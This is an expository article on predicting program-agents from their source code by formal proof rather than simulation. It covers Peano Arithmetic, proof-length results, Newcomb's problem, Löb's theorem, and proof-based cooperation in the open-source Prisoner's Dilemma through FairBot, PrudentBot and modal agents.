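# Predicting an agent by proof from its source code, without running it

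## Predicting a program by running it and by reasoning about it

A program's text determines what the program does with any given input, so anyone who has the text can predict the program's behaviour. The obvious method is to run a copy. Another method, prediction by proof, is to treat the text as a mathematical object and derive a theorem about the program's output, much as one can prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even without knowing the numbers. This method grew out of mathematical logic and the study of program correctness. Decision theorists adopted it because several of their standard puzzles involve an agent whose action someone has predicted. These puzzles become precise if the agent is a program and the predictor has its code, and one can then ask whether it matters how the predictor reached its conclusion.

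Here, an *agent* is a program that takes a description of its situation and returns an action. A *predictor* is a process that has the agent's source code and acts on a conclusion about the agent's output.

### Runs and traces

Source code is the text of a program in some programming language. The program takes in data (its input) and hands back a result (its output). Execution is the carrying out of its instructions one after another, usually by a machine, though a patient person with a pencil can do it too. The computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), gave a small example, which divides x by y through repeated subtraction and leaves the quotient in q and the remainder in r:

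```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y;  q := 1 + q)
```

With x = 7 and y = 2, the pair (r, q) has the values (7, 0), (5, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 3) on successive arrivals at the loop test. The test 2 ≤ 1 then fails, and the program stops with quotient 3 and remainder 1. The *trace* of a run is the full sequence of states the program passes through, so the trace here would also include the state between each subtraction and the addition that follows it, and the instruction due next at each point.

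*Simulation* is prediction using the trace. The predictor executes the agent's code step by step, or executes other code that passes through corresponding states. The definition includes other code because a predictor that first translates the agent into another programming language is still simulating it. It is harder to say how loose the correspondence can become before the process no longer counts as simulation.

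Hoare held that deduction from a program's text alone can, in principle, yield every consequence of executing it. For the division program, he gives a twelve-line formal proof that x = r + y × q and r < y when the program stops. The equation holds before the loop begins, because r is then x and q is 0. Each pass through the loop subtracts y from r and adds y to the product y × q, so the equation still holds afterwards. The loop ends only when y ≤ r is false, that is, when r < y. The proof covers every pair of numbers at once, without going through the four states listed above.

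Hoare attaches two reservations, both of which carry over to the prediction of agents. His theorem describes the result *provided that* the program stops. If y is 0 the program subtracts nothing for ever, and the theorem remains true while telling us nothing. A predictor that wants to know what an agent will return must therefore also establish that the agent returns something. The other reservation concerns hardware. A real computer stores integers only up to some maximum, and adding 1 to the maximum may halt the program, give the maximum again or give 0, depending on the design. A theorem about source code is a prediction about a physical machine only if the machine obeys the axioms used in the proof. (Someone who simulates the agent on a different computer relies on a similar assumption.)

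### Proofs about programs in Peano Arithmetic

Hoare wrote his proof in a system made for programs. Work on agents that predict one another mostly uses a system made for numbers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. A computer can therefore check proofs. It can also search for them, if only crudely, by generating every possible text in order of length and checking each one.

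*Peano Arithmetic* (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its language has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. PA has a few axioms governing these symbols, and the principle of induction: if 0 has some property, and x + 1 has the property whenever x does, then every number has it. Hoare's loop argument is an induction on the number of passes through the loop.

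PA has no words for programs or outputs, so statements about programs have to become statements about numbers. The device is Gödel numbering, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* as a purely mechanical routine that assigns numbers to symbols, formulas and whole proofs. Programs are texts as well and can have numbers in the same way, and so can traces. The Open Logic Project's *The Normal Form Theorem* presents the classical result here, due to the logician Stephen Kleene. There is a relation T(e, x, s) that holds when s codes the complete record of program number e working on input x, and a function U that extracts the output from such a record. Checking whether T holds for three given numbers is a routine calculation, which PA can express. The claim that program e returns y on input x then becomes

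∃s ( T(e, x, s) ∧ U(s) = y ),

or, in words, "some number codes a finished trace of e on x, and the result at the end of it is y". The sentence asserts that a trace exists without exhibiting one. A proof of it may supply the number s and check it, which amounts to copying the run into the proof, or it may get there by a general argument like Hoare's.

For any program f that halts on every input, PA has a proof of the correct output for each input. This is a version of representability, and Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses it to justify writing "f(x) = y" inside PA as if the language had a name for f. The result does not limit the length of the proof.

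"PA ⊢ φ" means that a PA proof of φ exists. Proofs have code numbers, so arithmetic also has a sentence meaning that some number codes a PA proof of φ, and □φ abbreviates that sentence. As Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, □φ can be a line in a PA proof, whereas PA ⊢ φ is our own assertion from outside the system. A proof about a program can therefore use □φ to take account of the program's own search for proofs. Critch adds a bounded version, □_k φ, which means that φ has a proof of at most k symbols. He counts symbols rather than lines because a three-line proof is no use if its first line is too long for any computer to store. Agents that must finish their search in finite time need the bounded version, because there are only finitely many texts of at most k symbols.

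A predictor is entitled to act on a proof if the proof system has *soundness*, the property that everything it proves is true. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives inside a formal system that two programs cooperate, then appeals to soundness to conclude that they really do. Predictions require only a weaker property. Claims about outputs have the form "there is a number such that ...", followed by something a finite calculation can check, and it is enough that the system proves no false claims of that form.

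Consistency is a weaker condition than this, because a consistent system can still prove something false about a program. If PA is consistent, adding the false axiom that PA is inconsistent creates no contradiction. But the enlarged system proves that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will eventually find one and halt, though the program actually runs forever. This can't happen with agents that always halt, because the system proves the correct output and would contradict itself if it also proved a different one.

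A predictor that finds no proof that the agent will cooperate cannot infer that the agent will defect. It may have checked every text up to a million symbols when the proof needs two million. Everything PA proves is true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes, but PA can prove its own soundness for a sentence φ, written "if □φ then φ", only when it already proves φ. This is Löb's theorem, the basis of cooperation between agents that reason about each other's proofs.

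### Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Two decision problems recur in this literature. William Newcomb devised the first, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published an analysis of it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it concludes that the agent will one-box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

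| | Predictor concluded "one box" | Predictor concluded "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent is a program A and the predictor has A's source code. A simulating predictor runs A on a description of the two boxes and fills the opaque one if A returns "one box". A proof-based predictor searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that A returns "one box" on this description, and fills the opaque box if it finds one. If the prediction is correct, the agent gets either $1,000,000 or $1,000.

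In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose once, without communicating, to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Critch uses these payoffs, with player 1's listed first:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1: D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the version with programs, each player receives the other's source code as input. Each player is an agent, and also a predictor if it uses what it reads. CooperateBot doesn't, since it returns C whatever the input. An early proposal was to cooperate only with an exact copy of oneself. Two copies of that program achieve (2, 2), but as Critch points out, a stray comment in one copy's code is enough to make them defect. To respond to what its opponent *does*, however the opponent is written, a program has to predict it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*,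 describe the exchange of source code as analogous to Newcomb's problem. The analogy is close because in both, what an agent receives depends on what a predictor concluded from its code.

Causal decision theory ranks actions by the outcomes they cause. It recommends two-boxing because the agent can no longer change the contents of the opaque box, and the other box adds $1,000 either way. It recommends defection because the agent's action does not cause the opponent's, and defecting yields one unit more whatever the opponent does.

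Critch finds it odd that a cooperating program benefits because its opponent read its code and predicted cooperation before the program output its decision. Rival theories, including functional decision theory, hold that the choice can bear on such a prediction without causing it.

### Where in the world is the agent?

The argument for two-boxing assumes the agent knows that it is the program facing the actual boxes and that the predictor has already finished its work. This is less clear if the predictor uses simulation, because the predictor's computer also ran A on the same description of the boxes, and A's code gives it no way to tell the two runs apart. If A might be the run inside the predictor, then returning "one box" might cause the $1,000,000 to go into the box, and a causal reasoner has to take that into account.

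Any agent that is part of the world it reasons about faces this difficulty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and controller and is not part of the game, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to affect. Her decision is a fact about that environment, and an environment much larger than she is may contain copies of her. If two robots have had the same experiences and run the same code, whether Emmy controls one or both depends on where she draws the boundary around herself. A physical description of the world doesn't specify that boundary, since it lists only particles and voltages. To use the description in making a decision, an agent must first identify the parts of the world that produce its output. The entry *Naturalized induction* (2014) on LessWrong, a discussion forum, describes the broader problem as building a reasoner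 that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as things in the physical world.

An *instance* of a program is a physical process that counts as running it. The robot in front of the boxes is an instance of A, and the simulating predictor's computer contained another. If the predictor worked by proof, its computer held formulas about A, and it is much less obvious whether the process in that computer was an instance of anything except a proof search.

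Three questions are easy to run together at this point:

- Does the predictor's process contain a run of the agent? This concerns the computation that the predictor carries out.
- Does the predictor's result depend on the agent's choice? This concerns how two outputs are related, wherever and however each of them comes about.
- Could the agent be located there? This concerns what the agent can rule out, given everything it observes.

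These questions can have different answers, but people seldom separate them, probably because a simulating predictor in Newcomb's problem invites the answer "yes" to all of them. Suppose a machine runs A from start to finish on exactly the description A will later receive, discards the output, and tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box. The machine's process contains a run of A, and A cannot rule out being that run, but whether the box contains money does not depend on A's choice.

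Suppose a predictor that works by proof replaces the coin-tossing machine, and A's code examines a billion chess positions, stores the best move, and then returns "one box" whatever the move was. The predictor needs only a short proof, because the chess loop ends after a fixed number of passes and the last line ignores its result. The proof includes none of the chess positions, and it is hard to see where in it an agent absorbed in chess could find itself. The prediction still depends on what A returns. If the last line returned "both boxes" instead, there would be no proof that A returns "one box", and the opaque box would stay empty. One might object that changing the line produces a different program, so the example shows only that the prediction depends on A's code, and not yet that it depends on A's choice.

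## How a proof settles an output that was never computed

The proof about the chess-playing agent could be short because the agent's last line ignored all the work before it. A proof can also skip work that the agent does use. The agent below, the Counter, one-boxes only if a long calculation comes out a certain way:

```
n := 0
repeat 10^100 times:  n := n + 2
if n is even, return "one box"; otherwise return "both boxes"
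```

A computer making 10^18 passes through the loop every second would need 10^82 seconds to finish. The universe is less than 10^18 seconds old, so nobody will predict the Counter by running it. In the four-line proof, n(i) is the value of n after i passes.

1. n(0) = 0 = 0 + 0, so n(0) is even.
2. If n(i) is even, then n(i) = m + m for some m. So n(i + 1) = m + m + 2 = (m + 1) + (m + 1), which is even too.
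3. By induction, n(i) is even for every i.
4. The loop ends after 10^100 passes, so n is even at the test and the program returns "one box".

If the Counter ran, n would be 14 after the seventh pass, but this state never occurs in the predictor. The proof uses the letters i and m for arbitrary numbers, and it doesn't contain the final value of n. The figure 10^100 matters only in line 4, where it guarantees that the loop ends. With a different figure there, the same proof would predict an agent that makes nine passes.

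Lines 1 to 3 assume that n has a value after i passes. The formal PA sentence about the Counter's output also includes the claim that some number codes a complete record of the run. Induction can prove this too, if the property to prove of i becomes "some number codes a correct record of the first i passes, and n is even at the end of it". For i = 0, the record is just the starting state, and any record of i passes can be extended to a record of i + 1. PA therefore proves that a record of all 10^100 passes exists, though no predictor could store one.

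This argument needs only IΣ1, a part of PA that restricts induction to properties of the form "there is a number such that ...". Claims about outputs have this form, and so does the property of having a record. Saitou and Noguchi (2026) work largely in IΣ1 in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, which presents computer-checked proofs of those theorems.

Pakhomov and Daoud (2026), in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, measured how much induction can shorten proofs. They compare two axiom systems that prove exactly the same theorems about arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. One has induction, and the other has a separate axiom for each prime p that lists the possible remainders on division by p. (For p = 2, the axiom is that every number is even or odd.) Both systems can prove that division with remainder works for every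 number and every divisor from 1 to 2^(2^n). With induction, the length of the proof grows only as a polynomial in n. Without it, every proof has more than 2^(2^n − 1) symbols, because it must use the axiom for some prime in the top half of that range, and that axiom alone is that long. For n = 6, that is more than nine billion billion symbols.

### An agent that compares payoffs

Another agent, the Comparer, one-boxes because it weighs the two actions. Its code contains the estimate that the predictor is right with probability 0.99. It works out the expected payoff of each action, which is the average payoff weighted by probability, and returns the action with the larger figure:

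- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The natural proof that the Comparer one-boxes derives these two figures, shows that 990,000 is greater than 11,000, and concludes that the program takes the branch that returns "one box". A trace of the Comparer would contain the same multiplications and the same comparison, probably in the same order. The proof leaves out bookkeeping, such as where the program stores each figure in memory. The Counter's proof, by contrast, left out almost everything except a single property that n has at the end of every pass.

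The Comparer has a less obvious proof too. Replace 0.99 by a letter q. The expected payoff of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by 2,000,000q − 1,001,000 dollars, which is positive whenever q is greater than 0.5005. Since 0.99 is greater than 0.5005, the Comparer one-boxes. The figures 990,000 and 11,000 appear nowhere in this version. It still contains a comparison, but of different numbers, and it covers every agent of the same design with a high enough q. So the amount of an agent's reasoning that a proof repeats depends on the proof as well as on the agent. (Whether a proof that repeats the reasoning thereby runs the agent is a separate question.)

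### Writing out a run as a proof

A proof can also repeat every step of the computation. For a Counter that makes only three passes, a predictor could derive n(1) = 0 + 2 = 2, then n(2) = 2 + 2 = 4, then n(3) = 4 + 2 = 6, and finally 6 = 3 + 3. This list of equations is both a proof and the trace of the computation.

Every run that halts has a proof of this sort. Saitou and Noguchi describe a very weak theory, R0, that proves little else. Its axioms are the rules for equality and facts about particular numbers: each sum and product, such as 2 + 2 = 4, the fact that 2 and 3 differ, and a list of the numbers below each given number. R0 has no induction and cannot even prove that x + 0 = x for all x. Yet for any program there is a formula that R0 proves for exactly those inputs on which the program halts. The proof of a halting agent's output is therefore, at worst, about as long as the run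 or somewhat longer.

How much longer depends on the encoding. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, sketches a way to describe the run of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in a number of symbols proportional to the number of steps. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) relies on the result for one program, a proof checker. If a statement has a proof of ℓ symbols, the system can prove that such a proof exists, using a number of symbols polynomial in ℓ. Agents that reason about one another's proof searches depend on this.

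Some agents have both a trace-like proof and a much shorter one. Take an agent that searches every text of at most n symbols for a PA proof of 0 = 1, and returns "both boxes" if it finds one and "one box" if it doesn't. Freund and Pakhomov (2017) point out in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* that a very weak theory can establish that there is no such proof by checking the candidates one at a time, but the number of candidates is exponential in n. In 1986 the logician Pavel Pudlák found a proof of the same fact with polynomial length. In Buss's account, it defines truth for formulas of at most n symbols, which PA can do, and then shows that every line of a short enough proof is true, whereas 0 = 1 is not. Truth works here as evenness did for the Counter. Pudlák and Harvey Friedman also showed that, for some fixed ε above zero, PA has no proof of the claim with fewer than n^ε symbols, so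 the length of even the shortest proof grows with n.

### Methods in between

*Static analysis* means drawing conclusions about a program from its code without running it on actual inputs. Its methods differ in how much of the program's state they track.

An *invariant* is a statement that every pass through a loop preserves, like Hoare's equation for the division program. "n is even" is an invariant of the Counter's loop. Somebody has to find the invariant, and the obvious candidate may fail. If the Counter tested whether n is divisible by 4, "n is divisible by 4" would not be an invariant, because n is 2 after the first pass. A stronger statement, which gives the exact value of n, works: after i passes, n = 2i. At the end n is 2 × 10^100, which is divisible by 4 because 10^100 is even.

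*Symbolic execution* goes through the code in order but uses letters in place of some of the values. At each branch it follows both sides and records the condition under which the program would take each. With q in place of 0.99, symbolic execution of the Comparer produces the expected payoffs as formulas in q and records that the program returns "one box" if q is greater than 0.5005. On the Counter, it would still have to step through the loop 10^100 times unless someone supplied an invariant.

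*Abstract interpretation* replaces each value with a coarse description and computes with the descriptions. An analyser might keep only "even", "odd" or "unknown" for each variable. It starts the Counter with n marked "even", applies the rule that even plus even is even, and finds the same mark after one pass. Further passes will change nothing, so it leaves the loop and evaluates the test. If a separate argument shows that the loop ends, the analyser has predicted the output in a few steps that resemble the program's own. It is debatable whether this counts as running the Counter on coarser data. The method gains speed by giving up precision. On the version that tests divisibility by 4, the mark "even" doesn't settle the test, so the analyser has to report that either action is possible. A well-designed analyser accounts for everything the program can do, but it often includes things the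 program can't do.

### What no predictor can do

Every predictor fails on some agent. Suppose a predictor always stops with a verdict, either "one box" or "both boxes". An agent that has the predictor's code can run it on the agent's own code (a standard construction gives a program access to its own text) and then do the opposite, so the verdict on this *contrary agent* is wrong.

The same argument shows that the halting problem is undecidable. Suppose a program H could decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Then one could write a program P that runs H on P itself, loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". Either output is wrong about P, so no such H exists.

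Rice's theorem, named after the logician Henry Gordon Rice, extends this to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, so long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Take the property of returning "one box". Given any program p and input x, build an agent that runs p on x, throws the result away, and returns "one box". This agent returns "one box" if p halts on x, and returns nothing if p doesn't. A method that decided, for every program, whether it one-boxes would therefore also decide whether p halts. For another property, the last instruction becomes a program that has it. (If programs that never halt have the property, the argument applies to its absence.)

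These theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, but a predictor usually has to predict only one agent. If that agent halts, a search through PA proofs with no limit on length will eventually find its output. Agents that never halt are harder, because PA can prove that some of them run forever, but not all. If it could prove this for all of them, searching for either a proof that a program halts or a proof that it runs forever would solve the halting problem.

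A predictor that simulates the contrary agent never finishes, because the agent runs the predictor, which runs the agent, and so on. A predictor that works by proof does finish, because it checks only texts of at most k symbols for a PA proof that the agent one-boxes. The agent carries out the same search, returns "both boxes" if it succeeds, and otherwise returns "one box". If the search succeeded, PA would prove that the agent one-boxes. It would also prove that the agent two-boxes, since PA can prove the result of any run that finishes, and so PA would be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, the search fails and the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent then takes only that box, which the predictor failed to predict, and earns $0.

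That argument is itself a prediction of the contrary agent, made without running it. Its length in PA follows from results in Buss's talk. "The contrary agent returns 'one box'" is true exactly when it has no PA proof of at most k symbols, and Friedman and Pudlák used a sentence with this property to obtain their lower bound. PA can derive the sentence from the claim that no contradiction has a proof below a certain length, polynomial in k. That claim has a proof of polynomial length. So the shortest proof that the agent one-boxes has more than k symbols but at most polynomially many, while the agent's own run goes through exponentially many texts. The agent defeats only one particular search, and a predictor who thinks of the longer proof can still learn the output with far less computation than running the agent would take.

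No general method can always predict what an agent will do much faster than running it, even if the agent is sure to halt. Suppose a method takes any program and a step limit t, and works out what the program returns within t steps, using only about √t steps itself. For a program that takes a hundred million steps, it would need about ten thousand. A contrary agent could apply the method to itself and return the opposite action well within t steps, so the method would be wrong. The *time hierarchy theorem* of complexity theory makes this argument precise. For the usual kind of Turing machine, running one program inside another adds roughly a logarithmic factor to the time, and the argument rules out any general saving much larger than that. The theorem limits how quickly a method can reach correct answers for all programs, including the time spent finding proofs. It does not imply that the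 proofs themselves are long, so it does not rule out a four-line proof for the Counter.

In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, which Buss discusses, Kurt Gödel asked how many steps the best possible machine needs to decide whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols. Gödel stated that the number grows at least in proportion to n, and Buss later proved this. Suppose a machine M needed only δn steps, for a very small fraction δ. M would then be wrong about a formula F that amounts to "M does not accept F within δn steps". If F is false, M has accepted a false formula as provable. If F is true, M has failed to accept it, even though F has a proof of at most n symbols, because a run of δn steps is short enough to write out in that space.

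Trial and error takes exponentially many steps, far more than this limit. Gödel thought it quite possible that a machine could manage with about n or n² steps. Buss notes that this would imply P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. He argues against it, saying that mathematics is inherently difficult for people and machines, and that some of this difficulty lies in questions about proofs of moderate length. His argument is plausible, but it rests on experience with mathematics rather than a theorem.

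### Stronger systems and shorter proofs

The length of the shortest proof depends on the predictor's axioms as well as on the agent. In 1936 Gödel announced that some theorems of PA have far shorter proofs in second-order arithmetic, which has variables for sets of numbers as well as for numbers. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of PA has a second-order proof of some length ℓ but no PA proof of length f(ℓ) or less. The same relation holds between third-order and second-order arithmetic, and between each higher order and the one below it.

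Gödel measured length in steps and never published a proof. Other logicians proved the version that counts symbols, beginning with Andrzej Mostowski in 1952. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gives what Buss describes as the first publicly known proof of Gödel's own claim, for arithmetic with the usual symbols for addition and multiplication. It shows that in some families of theorems, every theorem has a second-order proof with the same small number of steps, but no fixed number of steps is enough for every theorem's proof in PA.

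The contrary agent shows where such a saving can come from. Let its search limit k be 10^(10^100). Any PA proof that it one-boxes has more than k symbols, so nobody could ever write one down. The informal argument needed only one assumption beyond the agent's code, that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove this, but a predictor that works in second-order arithmetic can, and it can then infer that the search fails and the agent returns "one box". The length of this proof depends on the number of symbols in the expression for k, not on the size of k.

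A predictor that adopts a stronger system also has to trust more axioms, but this isn't always a real drawback. For example, the system ACA0 covers sets of numbers as well as numbers, but it proves no statement of arithmetic that PA doesn't, so a predictor that trusts PA's theorems about outputs can trust ACA0's equally. Pakhomov and Daoud mention another result of Pudlák's, that some proofs are shorter in ACA0 than in PA by an amount that grows like the sequence 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, in which each term is 2 raised to the power of the one before. Adding sets doesn't always help, though. According to *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, IΣ1 shortens some proofs super-exponentially compared with a weaker theory, primitive recursive arithmetic, but some systems that add a limited theory of sets to IΣ1 don't shorten proofs significantly further.

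## Agents that cooperate by proving things about each other

The contrary agent uses a predictor's code to make the prediction fail. When programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma can read each other's source code, each can be both agent and predictor, and both may gain if the predictions succeed. The oldest program to achieve this, *CliqueBot*, cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against all other programs, so it hardly predicts at all. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described it in the 1980s.

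In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz used the same program to illustrate *program equilibrium*. Players choose programs instead of actions, and a pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different one. Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium because each earns 2, while a player who switches to any other program faces defection and earns at most 1. Two copies of DefectBot, which always returns D, are also in equilibrium, so exchanging source code makes cooperation possible but doesn't rule out mutual defection.

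CliqueBot misses many chances to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues point out that two CliqueBots written with different Gödel numberings would defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of approved opponents, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it, and the program still couldn't evaluate an opponent that wasn't listed.

A more natural idea is to run the opponent's code and see what it does. This works on CooperateBot. When two such programs meet, however, neither ever returns an action, for the same reason that a simulation of the contrary agent never finishes. (As Levine explains, a small chance of acting without simulating, at each level, ends the regress.)

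### FairBot

Write X(Y) for the action that X returns when its input is Y's code. *FairBot* cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it:

FairBot(X) = C if and only if □[X(FairBot) = C].

FairBot's code has to refer to itself, which it can do through the same construction used for the contrary agent. Barasz and colleagues treat FairBot as a formula of arithmetic, because proofs about programs that call each other are messy and depend on delicate limits on proof length. If FairBot as defined here were run as a program, it would never return D, because its search for a proof would end only if it found one. Versions with a limit on proof length always return an action, and they also cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough.

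If PA is sound, FairBot is *unexploitable*: it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Two cooperating FairBots are therefore in program equilibrium, because any program that FairBot cooperates with must also cooperate, which earns it 2, and any program that FairBot defects against earns at most 1.

But do two FairBots cooperate? Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, and it seems equally consistent for both to find a proof or for neither to. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that they cooperate. Barasz and colleagues give a version of the proof for two FairBots with different code, FB₁ and FB₂. Let A be the statement "FB₁ cooperates with FB₂", and B the statement "FB₂ cooperates with FB₁". PA proves each of these lines:

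1. □B → A. If B has a proof, FB₁ cooperates, by its definition.
2. □A → B. The same holds for FB₂.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This combines lines 1 to 3.
5. A ∧ B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

PA proves B, so FB₁ cooperates, and PA proves A, so FB₂ cooperates too. The regress that defeats simulation doesn't arise, because lines 1 to 4 use FB₁'s condition for cooperating, the sentence □B, without simulating FB₂'s search.

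The two programs can use different proof systems, as long as both systems prove everything that some third system proves, and Löb's theorem and the argument above work in that third system. In an extreme example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. They still cooperate, because the whole argument works in plain PA.

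### Why Löb's theorem holds

According to Löb's theorem, if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. Bailitis notes that the theorem needs only four facts about □, whatever the details of the coding:

- If PA proves a sentence, PA also proves that the sentence is provable.
- PA proves the internal version of this, □χ → □□χ.
- PA proves that if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion.
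- For any φ there is a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ.

In effect, ψ is the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Here φ is "both FairBots cooperate", so line 4 of the FairBot argument is □φ → φ. The remaining steps, also in PA, are as follows.

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ). This is half of the equivalence that defines ψ.
2. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). Line 1 is provable, and provability carries over from premises to conclusions.
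3. □ψ → □□ψ. If ψ has a proof, PA can verify the proof.
4. □ψ → □φ. This combines lines 2 and 3.
5. □ψ → φ. If φ is provable, the FairBots find the proofs they need and cooperate.
6. ψ. Line 5 is what ψ amounts to.
7. □ψ. Line 6 has a proof.
8. φ. This follows from lines 5 and 7.

Only line 5 uses the FairBots' code. That step doesn't work for most sentences, because PA can't prove that the sentence is true if it has a proof. PA can prove this here because the programs act on the proof.

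*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* recommends an agent whose cooperation can be proved without the sentence ψ. The agent is based on a lemma named after James Payor and cooperates on a slightly different condition. Let x be "both agents cooperate", and suppose each agent cooperates if PA proves □x → x. PA then proves □(□x → x) → x. Since x trivially implies □x → x, if x is provable then so is □x → x, and both agents cooperate. This argument is a proof of □x → x, which is what the agents search for, so they cooperate.

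Two FairBots cooperate with each other because their rule makes cooperation the action that requires a proof. *CupodBot* ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") has the opposite rule and defects exactly when it proves that its opponent defects. The same argument, with C and D exchanged, shows that two CupodBots defect against each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* confirms this for versions with a high enough limit on proof length.

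If φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥, then □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved this, it would prove ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2, though it could safely defect and earn 3. Barasz and colleagues argue that exploiting such an opponent isn't unfair, using the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make the patient far sicker, but doesn't. This can be written as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus takes the role of CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks the patient should repay the virus by going out and infecting friends.

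*PrudentBot* cooperates with an opponent X if X passes two checks:

- The *cooperation check*: PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The *DefectBot check*: PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, ¬□⊥. PA+2 has the further axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

FairBot illustrates why the DefectBot check needs PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it could also prove that DefectBot cooperates only if PA were inconsistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1 can, because it includes the consistency of PA as an axiom. A PrudentBot that used PA for both checks would defect against FairBot and, for the same reason, against its own copies.

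PrudentBot's results against four opponents are:

- *FairBot.* It passes the DefectBot check, and PA can verify this. All that remains is that PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that FairBot does, and the other way round. By the argument for two FairBots, both cooperate.
- *A copy of itself.* PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, which fails the cooperation check, and PA+1 can prove it. The copies therefore cooperate by the same argument.
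- *CooperateBot.* It passes the cooperation check, but it also cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects and earns 3.
- *DefectBot.* It fails the cooperation check, and both defect.

Each cell gives the action of the agent on the left, then its opponent's.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

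PrudentBot can also fail to cooperate with an agent that, like FairBot, cannot be exploited. A commenter on the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* considers an agent that cooperates if PA proves that *PA proves* that its opponent cooperates. This agent cooperates with its own copies, but PrudentBot defects against it because PA+1 is too weak to prove that the agent defects against DefectBot. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 for the DefectBot check would cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues note more generally that using a stronger system for this check lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it less safe.

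### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot both belong to a class that Barasz and colleagues call *modal agents*. The action of a modal agent X against an opponent Z is given by a formula, built from statements of these two kinds:

- Z cooperates with X.
- Z cooperates with Y, where Y is one of a fixed list of simpler modal agents.

The formula may combine the statements using "and", "or", "not" and □, but each must stand inside a □. So only what is provable about Z affects X's action. PrudentBot's formula, with PA+1 written out as "PA together with ¬□⊥", is

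□[Z(PrudentBot) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [Z(DefectBot) = D]).

An agent has *rank* 0 if its formula mentions no other agents. FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot have rank 0, and PrudentBot has rank 1 because its formula mentions DefectBot.

When two modal agents meet, each one's action is defined in terms of the other's, and it isn't obvious that such a pair of definitions has exactly one solution. Without the □, it may not. If each agent copies the other's action, both "C, C" and "D, D" are solutions. If one copies and the other does the opposite, there is no solution. Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge had proposed looking for solutions of this sort, but Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several or none.

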